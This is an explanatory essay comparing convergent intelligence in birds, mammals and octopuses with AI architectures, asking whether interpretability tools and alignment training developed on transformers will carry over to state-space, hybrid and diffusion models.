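# Convergent intelligence in brains and AI models, and whether alignment methods carry over to new architectures

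## What the question is and the terms it needs

In biology, convergence occurs when separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait. Wings and eyes are the usual examples, but it also occurs in cognition. Crows, apes and octopuses all solve unfamiliar problems, though their brains are laid out very differently. Computer scientists have borrowed the word for artificial neural networks. A network's architecture is its fixed design, meaning which units or layers it has and how information flows between them. Two AI models with different architectures may still reach similar scores on the same tests, and some researchers think such models also become similar internally.

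*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tools for inspecting a language model's internals, points out that researchers developed most of these tools on a single architecture, the transformer. The training procedures used for alignment, which means making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend, also developed mostly on transformers. If another architecture replaces the transformer, these tools and procedures may or may not work on it.

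One hopeful argument starts from the animals and runs as follows:

1. Unrelated brains produce similar intelligence.
2. So AI models of different designs will come to share internal representations (the patterns of activity with which they encode inputs) and mechanisms.
3. So methods built on today's models will work on tomorrow's.

Each step can fail separately. Line 1 might be true only because the animals inherited the relevant machinery from a common ancestor. Line 2 might be false even if the brains evolved their abilities independently, since similar abilities can rest on different internal mechanisms. Line 3 might be false even if line 2 is true, because a tool can depend on a detail the two models don't share, such as the layer at which a piece of information appears.

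Alignment methods could also carry over to new architectures even if intelligence doesn't converge. A training procedure that needs only a model's outputs and a way to adjust its weights might work on nearly any architecture, whatever happens inside the model.

### Three levels at which two systems can match

In the 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed explaining any information-processing device at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The computational level describes what the register does, which is addition, and the rules addition obeys, such as that the order of the items doesn't change the total. The algorithmic level describes how the register represents numbers, for example in base ten, and the steps it follows to add them. The implementation level describes its physical parts, such as gears or transistors.

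It helps to compare brains and AI models in three respects: what they do, how they represent their inputs, and by what mechanism they get from input to output. This differs slightly from Marr's scheme, which puts representation and algorithm together on the middle level. They deserve separate treatment because two systems can be alike in one and differ in the other, and because researchers use different tools to study them.

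Three cash registers all print 12 when a clerk enters 7 and 5. Register A stores numbers in base ten and adds column by column from the right, carrying as it goes. Register B adds the same way but in binary, storing the total as 1100. Register C stores numbers in base ten but looks up each pair in a stored table, which covers totals up to 99. A and B use the same procedure on different representations, while A and C use the same representation with different procedures. A customer who sees only receipts can't tell any of them apart until a total reaches 100, when C fails and the other two still work. That failure matters most for safety, because it shows that two systems that agree on every test so far may disagree on the next input, depending on their mechanisms.

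Barez and colleagues draw a matching distinction for neural networks. Under "weak universality", separately trained models arrive at the same algorithms, possibly in different internal codes, like registers A and B. Under "strong universality", the codes themselves converge. (The best-known statement of the strong version is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024.) According to the survey, fine-grained insights would carry over more readily if the strong version held. If only the weak version holds, those insights may apply only to a particular model family or task.

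Mechanism is also the hardest level to establish. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining elements, with clock arithmetic as the simplest case. One team proposed an account of the learned algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and gave a framework that covered them. Since even these small networks took three attempts to explain, a claim that two large models share a mechanism needs a good deal of evidence.

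### The architectures

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. In a **transformer** these vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between tokens. The network computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add to the vector rather than overwriting it, so if h enters the layer, h + Attention(h) + MLP(h′) leaves it, where h′ = h + Attention(h). This running sum is called the "residual stream". Barez and colleagues count its additive form among the main reasons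 transformers lend themselves to analysis, since the final vector can be split into what each component added. The drawback of attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and memory use grows too, because the model must keep the keys and values of every token so far.

A **state-space model**, such as Mamba, carries a state of fixed size instead of a record of earlier tokens, and updates that state at each token. In the simplest form, the new state is A times the old state plus B times the input, and the output is computed from the state alone. In Mamba, the equivalents of A and B depend on the current token, so the model can retain some information and discard the rest. Because the state's size is fixed, reading the millionth token takes no more computation than reading the tenth. However, the model can't look back at an earlier token and can use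 only the information about it that remains in the state.

Linear attention belongs to the same recurrent family and uses a matrix as its state. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one variety, Kimi Delta Attention. For each new token, the layer retrieves the value that the state currently associates with the token's key, compares it with the new value, and writes only the difference into the state, while old information decays. **Hybrid models** mix linear-attention or state-space layers with ordinary attention layers. The AliceAI model has three linear-attention layers for each ordinary one, so most layers need less computation and a few can still access the whole text. The choice of recurrent rule has some effect on ability. In trials on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing an older rule with Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores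 by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

**Diffusion language models** typically start from a sequence of blanks or noise and refine many positions at once over repeated passes (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*). The models described so far instead write from left to right and cannot revise a token once they have produced it. The network that does the refining in a diffusion model may itself be a transformer. But interpretability researchers commonly use the predicted next token, such as "yes" or "no" to a harmful request, to measure what a component contributes, and this method doesn't carry over directly because a diffusion model has no single next token.

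Large released models already use these alternatives. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model with downloadable weights, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026. It is a hybrid, like its predecessor Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Kimi (2026) announced in July. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, of which its model card lists 69 with Kimi Delta Attention and 24 with full attention. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the newer model keeps the 69 and changes the other 24 to sparse attention, in which a learned indexer picks at most 2,048 earlier positions for each query. *Attention mechanism distribution*, a wider tally of open models that Raschka maintains, lists 15 in the linear-attention group and another seven with Mamba-style or similar recurrent layers, most of them from Nvidia's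 Nemotron series.

DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, has stayed with the transformer. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a "hybrid attention architecture", where "hybrid" refers to combining two ways of compressing the stored keys and values. The model has no recurrent layers. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 10% of the stored keys and values that the company's previous model needed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller successor that splits its 40 layers into an encoder and a decoder of 20 each.

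Both companies have also altered the residual stream, which in the standard design is a running sum of the layers' outputs. DeepSeek-V4 widens it into several parallel streams and mixes them with a learned matrix at every layer. Kimi K3 lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. So even a model that counts as a transformer can depart from the running sum that made transformers convenient to study.

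### Convergence and common descent

Biologists distinguish convergence from homology, which is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. One organ can show both. Bird and bat wings are convergent as wings, because the last common ancestor of the two groups could not fly, but they are homologous as forelimbs, because both have the arm bones they inherited from that ancestor.

AI models also inherit features from earlier models. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so any similarity between the two is inherited, even though about a quarter of the layers now use a different kind of attention. Companies reuse each other's designs too. K3.1 Pro's sparse attention came from DeepSeek, and GLM-5.3-Flash, from a third developer, combines Kimi Delta Attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention and widened residual stream. Training can also copy behaviour directly. In the last stage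 of DeepSeek-V4's training, a single model learns to match the outputs of several specialist models, a technique called distillation.

Shared training data is harder to classify. The web could be treated as an environment to which separately built models adapt, as sharks and dolphins adapted to water, and then similar internals would count as convergence. It could also be treated as a kind of parent, since web text already comes sorted into human categories and now includes a lot of writing by earlier models. Either way, if models resemble each other because they learned from the same text, a model that learns mainly from its own trial and error may not resemble them.

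If the only question is whether a tool will work on next year's model, homology may be enough, provided that model shares a lineage with today's. Expecting the tool to work on a system built from scratch requires convergence.

### The methods

A **probe** is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as they process an input. To build one for truthfulness, a researcher runs true and false statements through the model, records the activations at some layer, and fits a direction that separates the two sets. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

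A **steering vector** is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One way to compute one is to take the average activations on requests the model refuses and subtract the average on requests it answers. Adding the difference during generation makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing it makes refusal less likely. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in language models, though Barez and colleagues caution that finding such a direction doesn't rule out other structures that also matter.

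A **sparse autoencoder** is a small second network used to separate the properties that individual neurons in a language model mix together. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model packs more features (directions that correspond to recognisable properties of the input) into its activations than it has dimensions. The autoencoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Its training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total size of the entries. Ideally, each entry then stands for one property. A low rebuilding error doesn't prove that the method has worked, because the autoencoder may reproduce the activations without capturing the computation that produced them.

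A **circuit** is the set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction head circuit, a pair of attention heads that continues repeated patterns. One head tags each token with the token before it. The other looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling its parts or swapping in activations from another input. Circuit analysis depends on the architecture more than the other methods here do. For example, a pure state-space model has no attention heads, so it cannot contain the induction head circuit in the same form.

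**Preference training** targets a model's behaviour without specifying how attention heads or any other internal components should produce it. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. Later versions replace some of the human judgements with another AI model's, or skip the separate reward model.

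### Three kinds of transfer

"Will it work on the new model?" can mean three different things.

*Transfer of an artefact* means reusing a finished object, such as adding one model's steering vector to another model. It requires the most similarity between the models. A steering vector for the residual stream of Kimi K3 is a list of 7,168 numbers, so it can't be added to the residual stream of a narrower model. Equal width wouldn't be enough either. As Barez and colleagues explain, no operation in the standard residual stream singles out particular axes, so two models can hold the same information in differently rotated coordinates. In practice, somebody first has to learn a translation between the two models.

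*Transfer of a method* means that the procedure works when rerun from scratch on a new architecture. For example, a researcher has transferred the method if they collect refused and answered requests on Mamba, compute a new difference of averages and successfully steer the model with it, even if the resulting vector looks nothing like the transformer's.

*Transfer of a finding* means that a result established on one model also holds for another. For example, the result that one direction mediates refusal might or might not hold in a hybrid.

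Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at another. The search for a refusal direction could work on a new architecture and show that no single direction is enough, in which case the method has transferred but the finding hasn't. Or the new model could have a single refusal direction in different coordinates, so that the finding holds but the old vector is useless. An artefact that carried over would give developers a working monitor on the day a model finished training, whereas a method that carries over still needs new data and new checks for every model. Line 3 of the opening argument is only about methods, and a method can work on two models whose internals have little in common.

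## Similar abilities from separately evolved brains in birds and mammals

Much of the support for the claim that unrelated brains produce similar intelligence comes from corvids, the family of crows, ravens and jays. In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, Onur Güntürkün, who studies bird brains at Ruhr University Bochum, says that a bird with a 10-gram brain does roughly what a chimpanzee does with 400 grams. This comparison needs evidence that the abilities really are similar and that birds and mammals evolved them separately.

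### How ravens and crows compare with primates

The broadest comparison uses tasks that Esther Herrmann and colleagues designed to compare young children with chimpanzees and orangutans. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted the tasks for ravens, which have beaks instead of hands, and gave them to eight hand-raised birds at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months. Nine tasks tested skills for dealing with the physical world, such as keeping track of food after the experimenter moved its hiding place. The other six tested social skills, such as following a person's gaze.

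The young ravens performed much like adult apes on quantities, causal reasoning, social learning, communication and "theory of mind", but not on spatial tasks. Their skills were already well developed at four months. Pika and colleagues had expected ravens to do worse than apes in the physical domain, so the results on quantities and causal reasoning contradicted their prediction. Still, only seven birds finished, the social-learning score rests on three trials per bird in each round, and the two experimenters had raised the ravens. The "theory of mind" heading is also too broad, since it includes gaze following, which Pika and colleagues describe as only a precursor.

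Similar scores wouldn't show that ravens and apes think alike, even with more birds, so it helps to look at how performance declines as a task gets harder. Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, did this for working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. They trained two carrion crows for about ten months on a task that other researchers had given to monkeys. The crow sees two to five coloured squares, which disappear briefly and return with one colour changed. It earns a reward by pecking the changed square.

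The two crows chose correctly on 94% and 95% of trials with two squares, 82% each with three, 74% and 78% with four, and 56% and 57% with five. Balakhonov and Rose estimated that the birds held 3.1 items when shown four, which is within the range for monkeys and healthy people. They summarise this as a capacity of "about four", which is a little high. A second method gave 3.4, but it fitted the data worse than a straight line did. Estimates for rhesus monkeys range from two to four items, depending on the laboratory and the task, and those for pigeons from one to two.

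Crows and monkeys also share an odd limitation. In both, a square becomes harder to remember mainly when there are other squares on the same side. The crows' accuracy fell from 96% with one square on the target's side to 78% with two and 58% with three, while squares on the opposite side made little difference. A shared quirk is better evidence for a similar mechanism than a shared score is. Beyond four items, however, the amount of information the monkeys retained levelled off, whereas the amount the crows retained dropped. Balakhonov and Rose leave open whether the same mechanism limits both species, and it would be hard to conclude more from a study of two crows.

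### Different anatomy, similar wiring

In both birds and mammals, complex cognition is most closely tied to the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. The mammalian pallium consists mostly of neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. Birds have almost no layered cortex. Their pallial neurons are grouped in clusters called nuclei, and the largest group of clusters forms the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). Another clustered structure, the hyperpallium, lies above it. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago, and the two pallia have changed a great deal since (Zaremba, 2025, *Development and Evolution of Pallial Cell Types and Structures in Amniotes*).

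For the first half of the twentieth century, neuroanatomists took the missing neocortex as a sign that birds acted largely on reflex. Harvey Karten, then a young neuroanatomist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, undermined this view in the 1960s by tracing the connections in pigeon brains. The supposedly reflexive DVR turned out to contain circuits much like those of the neocortex. In both, sensory signals pass through three groups of neurons, and later work found the same arrangement in the hyperpallium:

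| Role in the circuit | Mammal neocortex | Bird DVR | Bird hyperpallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: receives signals from the thalamus, a relay for the senses | Layer 4 | Entopallium | Interstitial apical part |
| Integration: combines signals within the pallium | Layers 2 and 3 | Dorsal nidopallium | Intercalated and densocellular parts |
| Output: sends results to the rest of the brain | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium | Apical part |

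In 1969 Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited this circuit from their common ancestor. A few decades later Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, argued instead that the neocortex and the DVR must have evolved separately, because they grow from different regions of the embryonic pallium.

Circuits that do the same job might come to look alike without a common origin, which weakens Karten's argument. Puelles's argument is weaker if an inherited circuit might survive while the way embryos build it slowly changes. According to Quanta Magazine, the two camps spent decades refining their own methods, one comparing adult wiring and the other embryos, without settling the disagreement.

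The resemblance extends beyond the three-station circuit. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* (Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues, 2013) uses four decades of tracing studies to map 52 regions of the pigeon forebrain and 344 connections between them. Like the cortex of cats and macaques, the pigeon forebrain is a "small-world" network, meaning that neighbouring regions are densely connected but a signal can still reach any region in a few steps (2.4 on average). This is weak evidence on its own, since power grids are small-world networks too. Stronger evidence is that the best-connected hubs include the hippocampus and a region that resembles the prefrontal cortex, which mammals use for planning and working memory.

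### The three studies of February 2025

In February 2025 the journal *Science* published three papers that brought the adult and embryonic evidence together. All three teams used chickens.

*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) compared chicks, mice and geckos. The researchers injected embryos with a labelled molecule that dividing cells build into their DNA. Neurons that form shortly after the injection keep the label, so the researchers could later see where neurons born on a given day had settled and which stage of the sensory circuit they had joined.

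In the mouse neocortex, deep-layer neurons form early, input neurons follow, and the integrating neurons of layers 2 and 3 come last. The order is different in the chick DVR, where input neurons form first and the last neurons to form settle outside the circuit. The hyperpallium was the better candidate for inheritance because it grows from the same embryonic region as the neocortex. But hyperpallial neurons born on day six and day eight settled in all three stations, so a neuron's birth date there doesn't predict its role. In geckos, the small layered cortex begins with output neurons, as in mice, and the DVR begins with input neurons, as in chicks. The gecko results come from eight embryos, too few for statistical tests.

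A mismatch in the birth order of neurons would mean little if that order varied freely between species anyway. To rule this out, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues point to their group's earlier work on the cerebellum, which birds, reptiles and mammals certainly inherited from a common ancestor. Using the same method there, the group found that birth order was tightly conserved.

They then measured gene activity in individual early-born neurons, 3,123 from chicks and 3,634 from mice, and used an algorithm to group the neurons by similarity. The excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire and carry signals between brain areas, fell into six groups. Four of these groups each came almost entirely from a single species. The inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other neurons, fell into four groups, and each group contained neurons from both species.

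Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also simulated both circuits as random networks that grew by adding neurons at the observed rates. The two networks developed similar spontaneous activity, which the team read as a sign that similar demands shaped the circuits. The simulation is the weakest part of the paper, because its connections are random within each region and leave out most of what real circuits do.

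*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the second *Science* paper, covered the whole adult chicken pallium rather than only its early-born neurons. The team measured gene activity in 91,829 cells from five chickens and compared them with cells from mice and green anole lizards, using three matching methods to avoid relying on any one. Nearly all of the chicken's 17 inhibitory types had a clear counterpart in the mouse, as did excitatory neurons in two parts of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Elsewhere the excitatory types had diverged substantially. "You can build the same circuits from different cell types," Bastienne Zaremba told Quanta Magazine.

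Their most surprising result is that neurons in two regions of the chicken brain, the hyperpallium and the nidopallium (a large part of the DVR), start out in separate parts of the embryo and become similar late in development. This is a problem for both sides of the old dispute. It shows that a different embryonic origin doesn't guarantee a different kind of neuron, so similar neurons in adult birds and mammals aren't proof of inheritance from a common ancestor.

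The third team compared the DNA that controls the genes. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that helps switch on a gene in particular cells when regulatory proteins bind to a combination of short sites within it. Two species can keep the same combination even after the surrounding sequence has become unrecognizable. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, the preprint of the third paper, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict which type of brain cell uses a given stretch of DNA. They trained separate networks on mouse, human and chicken data, then gave the mouse and human networks chicken DNA. The networks matched the brain's non-neuronal support cells almost one to one across species. Inhibitory neurons were also very similar, while excitatory neurons had diverged more.

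All three teams found one exception among the excitatory neurons. Cells in the mesopallium, another part of the bird's DVR, resemble neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Karten's scheme instead pairs the deep layers with the arcopallium. In their preprint, Hecker and colleagues also paired the cortex's upper layers with the nidopallium and hyperpallium, but the abstract of the published *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison* no longer includes that pairing.

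The researchers disagree on what to call the mesopallial match. Zaremba and colleagues describe it as a homology. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also require homologous cells to share a developmental history, so they would call cells convergent if they match in gene activity but arise in different embryonic regions. Fernando García-Moreno is a senior author of both papers. Part of the old dispute is therefore about definitions, which more sequencing won't settle.

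The experts Quanta Magazine consulted disagreed about whose ideas the findings supported. Maria Tosches of Columbia University thought they proved Puelles right. Güntürkün, a former postdoc of Karten's, thought they fitted Karten's ideas better, and García-Moreno said that Karten and Puelles had both been right. Karten was right that the circuits are alike, and the new evidence favours Puelles on where they came from.

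The three papers are not fully independent of one another, given García-Moreno's double role. A larger limitation is that they studied chickens, which are not considered as intelligent as ravens. The best evidence about how the avian pallium evolved and the best evidence of avian intelligence therefore come from different species.

### Neurons tuned to number

Recordings from crows help close that gap because they capture neural activity during a cognitive task. The best-studied case is number, where researchers can compare behaviour and neural code under nearly identical conditions.

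*Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) reviews a task in which an animal sees a display of dots, remembers the number through a short delay, and responds if the next display has the same number. The experimenters vary the size, density and total area of the dots, so the animal can't succeed by judging how much of the screen is covered. Carrion crows, rhesus monkeys and people have all done versions of this task, and the people had too little time to count.

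All three make the same pattern of errors. They confuse neighbouring numbers more than distant ones, and they need a larger gap to separate large numbers than small ones. Weber's law describes the second effect. If I is a quantity and ΔI is the smallest difference from it that a subject can reliably notice, then

ΔI / I = c,

where c is a constant called the Weber fraction. A lower fraction means finer discrimination. For a target number n, Nieder calculates it separately on each side, as (n − n_S) / n_S for the nearest distinguishable smaller number n_S, and as (n_L − n) / n for the nearest larger one, n_L.

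With a Weber fraction of 0.5, which is about what crows achieve with small numbers, the thresholds are 2.7 and 6 for a target of 4, and 6.7 and 15 for a target of 10. The gap above 10 is wider than the gap below it (5 against 3.3), but the ratio is 1.5 in both directions. The curve of mistaken matches is therefore lopsided on an ordinary number line, with a longer tail towards large numbers, and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Fechner's law, which often accompanies Weber's, accounts for this by making the subjective size S of a quantity I proportional to its logarithm: S = k log(I).

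Crows obey both laws, though less precisely than primates. For target numbers from 2 to 5, the average Weber fraction was 0.49 for two crows and 0.36 for two monkeys. For numbers from 4 to 30, it was 1.42 for crows and 0.55 for both monkeys and people. Nieder attributes part of this larger gap to the test, which did not require precision because it offered the crows only widely spaced alternatives.

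The neurons show the same pattern as the behaviour. Ditz and Nieder (2020), in *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity*, recorded from 376 neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) of two crows while the birds judged displays of one to four dots. Many researchers regard the NCL as the bird equivalent of the prefrontal cortex. When the dots appeared together, 12% of the neurons were tuned to number. A neuron tuned to three, for example, fires most when the crow sees three dots, less for two or four, and even less for one. When the dots appeared one after another, 17% were tuned to number, and these were mostly different neurons.

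During the delay, a further group of neurons, 10% of the total, responded to the remembered number whichever way the dots had appeared. Ditz and Nieder trained a linear classifier, the same kind of tool as AI researchers' probes, to read the number from this group's activity after one type of display. They then tested it on the other type. It was right 43% to 45% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Monkeys also have separate neurons for the two types of display and a further group that holds the number in memory regardless of the type.

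The tuning curves of crow and monkey neurons also have similar shapes. Nieder reports that in both species the curves grow broader as the preferred number rises, are symmetrical when plotted on a logarithmic scale, and have comparable widths. The animals' judgements probably depend on these neurons, since the cells fire less when the crow is about to make a mistake. On error trials, their response to the preferred number fell to 84% of its usual level for dots shown in sequence and 78% for dots shown together. This evidence is correlational, and stronger proof would require disturbing the neurons and showing that the judgements change.

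So crows and monkeys match in their behaviour and in how their neurons represent number. The NCL lies in the nidopallium, one of the regions where Zaremba found that the chicken's excitatory neurons differ substantially from those of mammals. If the same is true of crows, different kinds of neurons produce similar codes in the two animals. But nobody yet knows whether the two brains compute the number of dots by the same steps, and a logarithmic code could arise in more than one way. Number-tuned units even appear in artificial networks trained to recognise objects.

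Common descent may also explain part of the match. Fish, amphibians and reptiles can tell larger quantities from smaller ones, so the ancestor of birds and mammals probably could too. So far, only people, other primates and some birds have learned to pick out any given number on demand. Nieder predicts that amphibians and non-avian reptiles never will. If he is right, crows and monkeys may have inherited a rough sense of quantity and separately evolved the ability to use it flexibly.

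### Four features that may be hard to replace

If two lineages arrive at the same solution separately, it may be because few other solutions work. Onur Güntürkün, Roland Pusch and Jonas Rose applied this reasoning to whole brains in *Why Birds Are Smart* (2024). They noted that corvids and parrots manage without a large brain or a layered cortex, so complex cognition must not require either. They then proposed four features that clever birds and clever mammals share and that may be "hard to replace":

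- a large number of neurons in the associative parts of the pallium, which combine information rather than handling raw sensation or movement
- an area that works like the prefrontal cortex
- a dense supply of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and learning, to the associative areas
- neural activity that can hold information in working memory and update it flexibly

The first item helps explain how such small brains can do so much. According to Pika and colleagues, songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. The NCL fits the second item, and its neurons that hold numbers in memory are an example of the fourth.

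Pigeons have an NCL too, and Shanahan and colleagues place a prefrontal-like region among the hubs of the pigeon's network, yet pigeons hold only one or two items in working memory. So a prefrontal-like area isn't enough on its own for complex cognition. This is consistent with the proposal, which claims that complex cognition requires the four features, not that they guarantee it. A clever animal that lacked one of the features would refute the proposal, but birds and mammals can't provide that test because the list consists of features they share. They could also share some of these features because both built on the same inherited parts, in which case the features might be hard to replace only when starting with a vertebrate brain.

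### What the common ancestor already had

How much the two lineages inherited from their common ancestor therefore matters. That ancestor had neurons, a pallium and the ability to learn. It very likely also had the inhibitory cell types, since researchers have found matching ones even in lampreys, jawless fish whose line split off much earlier. The conserved hippocampal neurons suggest that the two lineages inherited those too. Zaremba also credits the ancestor with the main divisions of the lower forebrain and, more tentatively, a small layered cortex like the one lizards and turtles still have.

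The pallium expanded later. Fossils suggest that early members of the group had small brains for their bodies, and a smaller forebrain relative to the rest of the brain than modern birds and mammals have, so each lineage must have expanded its pallium separately. The three-station circuit is harder to date because soft tissue leaves little trace. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues note that nobody has described such a circuit in amphibians and that an early report of one in fish didn't hold up, which would be odd if the circuit were ancient. They concede that their methods can't rule out that the ancestor already had the circuit, and that natural selection preserved it because it was useful while the way embryos build it gradually changed. They find this less likely because they know of no other inherited brain circuit whose development differs so much between species.

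Their judgement seems right on the present evidence. The circuit's excitatory neurons differ between birds and mammals in when they form, in their gene activity and, in the case of the DVR, in where they come from, so the inheritance account has to account for several differences at once. But although the circuits were assembled separately, many of their parts are older than the split between birds and mammals. The two groups are therefore good evidence that brains with a common stock of cell types can reach similar abilities, and even similar neural codes, through different layouts, but they can't show what happens when the cell types differ too. They resemble two neural networks that use the same kinds of layer in different arrangements more than they resemble a transformer and a state-space model.

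## Octopuses, insects and the limits of the animal evidence

Birds and mammals both inherited a pallium from their common ancestor, so a stricter test of convergence needs animals that share less inherited brain structure. Cephalopods, molluscs such as octopuses, cuttlefish and squid, come much closer to meeting that requirement. Their last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago, according to the Brooks Institute's review *Cephalopod Cognition and Sentience* (2025). That ancestor probably had a very simple nervous system, and Mallatt and Feinberg hold in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* (2021) that it had no brain.

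The octopus brain forms a ring around the oesophagus and has more than 30 lobes. Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022), in *Cephalopod Behavior*, put about two thirds of the animal's 500 million neurons outside the brain, mostly in the arms. If a brain like this works on the same principles as a mammal's, common descent is a much weaker explanation than it was for crows.

### The octopus's memory circuit

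The best place to look is the vertical lobe, which octopuses need in order to learn which objects to attack and which to avoid. It has about 25 million cells, not far short of the 40 million or so neurons in a human hippocampus. Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023), in *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, cut a piece of it into 892 slices, each 30 nanometres thick, photographed them with an electron microscope and traced 516 cell processes through the stack. Signals take the following path:

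1. About 1.8 million nerve fibres bring in visual information that a neighbouring lobe has already processed.
2. Each fibre passes its signal to about 12 "simple amacrine" cells. There are some 22 million of these, and each receives input from only one fibre.
3. The simple cells converge on the large output neurons, which an older count put at 65,000. These are the only way out of the lobe.
4. In parallel, about 400,000 "complex amacrine" cells each collect dozens to hundreds of inputs and also connect to the output neurons. They probably inhibit them, which would subtract the general level of activity and leave the signal specific to the object.

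Learning happens at step 2, where a fibre's connection to a simple cell grows stronger with use. Bidel and colleagues think the simple cell then releases nitric oxide, which makes the incoming fibre transmit more strongly. The cell partly wraps around the fibre's ending, so the gas should affect that connection and few others. In their tentative account, when an octopus gets a shock for attacking a certain shape, the connections that carry the shape's features grow stronger. The next time the shape appears, the output neurons respond more strongly and suppress the attack. Training an octopus this way takes about ten trials.

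The wiring diagram comes from one animal and covers less than a ten-thousandth of the lobe. A smaller sample from another part of the same lobe showed the same connections, and earlier recordings suggest that the main connections work similarly throughout the lobe. The inhibitory role of the complex cells is inferred from chemical staining and those recordings. Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe*, reanalysed the same tissue, so their follow-up doesn't test whether other octopuses have the same circuit. They also note that long-term memories are probably stored elsewhere in the brain.

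### The same plan in flies and mammals

Other animals also have this arrangement, in which a signal spreads over many cells and then converges on a few. Insects have it in the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, and vertebrates have it in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement.

| | Octopus vertical lobe | Fruit fly mushroom body | Mammalian cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|
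| Input | 1.8 million fibres | About 50 odour channels | Mossy fibres |
| Middle layer | 22 million simple amacrine cells | About 2,000 Kenyon cells | Granule cells |
| Inputs per middle cell | 1 | About 6 | About 4 |
| Output | Large output neurons | A few dozen output neurons | Purkinje cells |

Spreading the signal makes similar inputs easier to tell apart. Two fruits may activate mostly the same odour channels in a fly, but each Kenyon cell responds to a particular combination of about six channels, and 50 channels allow nearly 16 million such combinations. The two smells therefore activate sets of Kenyon cells that overlap less than the channels do, so the fly can learn to avoid one fruit by adjusting connections that the other fruit's smell hardly activates.

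An octopus's simple cells each have one input, so they can't respond to a combination of features. Suppose an output neuron should fire for bright circles and dark triangles, but not for dark circles or bright triangles. Let b be 1 for bright objects and 0 for dark ones, and let c be 1 for circles and 0 for triangles. If the neuron adds up single-feature signals, it computes w₁b + w₂c and fires when the total exceeds a threshold t. The objects it should respond to require w₁ + w₂ > t and 0 > t, which add up to w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The objects it should ignore require w₁ < t and w₂ < t, so w₁ + w₂ < 2t. No choice of weights and threshold satisfies both. Adding a middle cell that fires only for bright circles would solve the problem.

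Bidel and colleagues therefore call individual simple cells computationally redundant. They propose that several hundred simple cells, which run in a bundle with a few complex ones, together do the work of one Kenyon cell. This hypothesis is based on anatomy, and nobody has tested it by recording from such a bundle. If it is right, an octopus combines inputs in groups of several hundred cells, whereas a fly does so in single cells.

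The hippocampus is a looser match. Much like the fibres entering the vertical lobe, some of its fibres have large endings on excitatory cells and small ones on inhibitory cells, and the large endings strengthen by releasing more transmitter. But cells in one region of the hippocampus excite one another in loops, whereas Bidel and colleagues found fewer loops than expected by chance in the vertical lobe, where signals run almost entirely one way.

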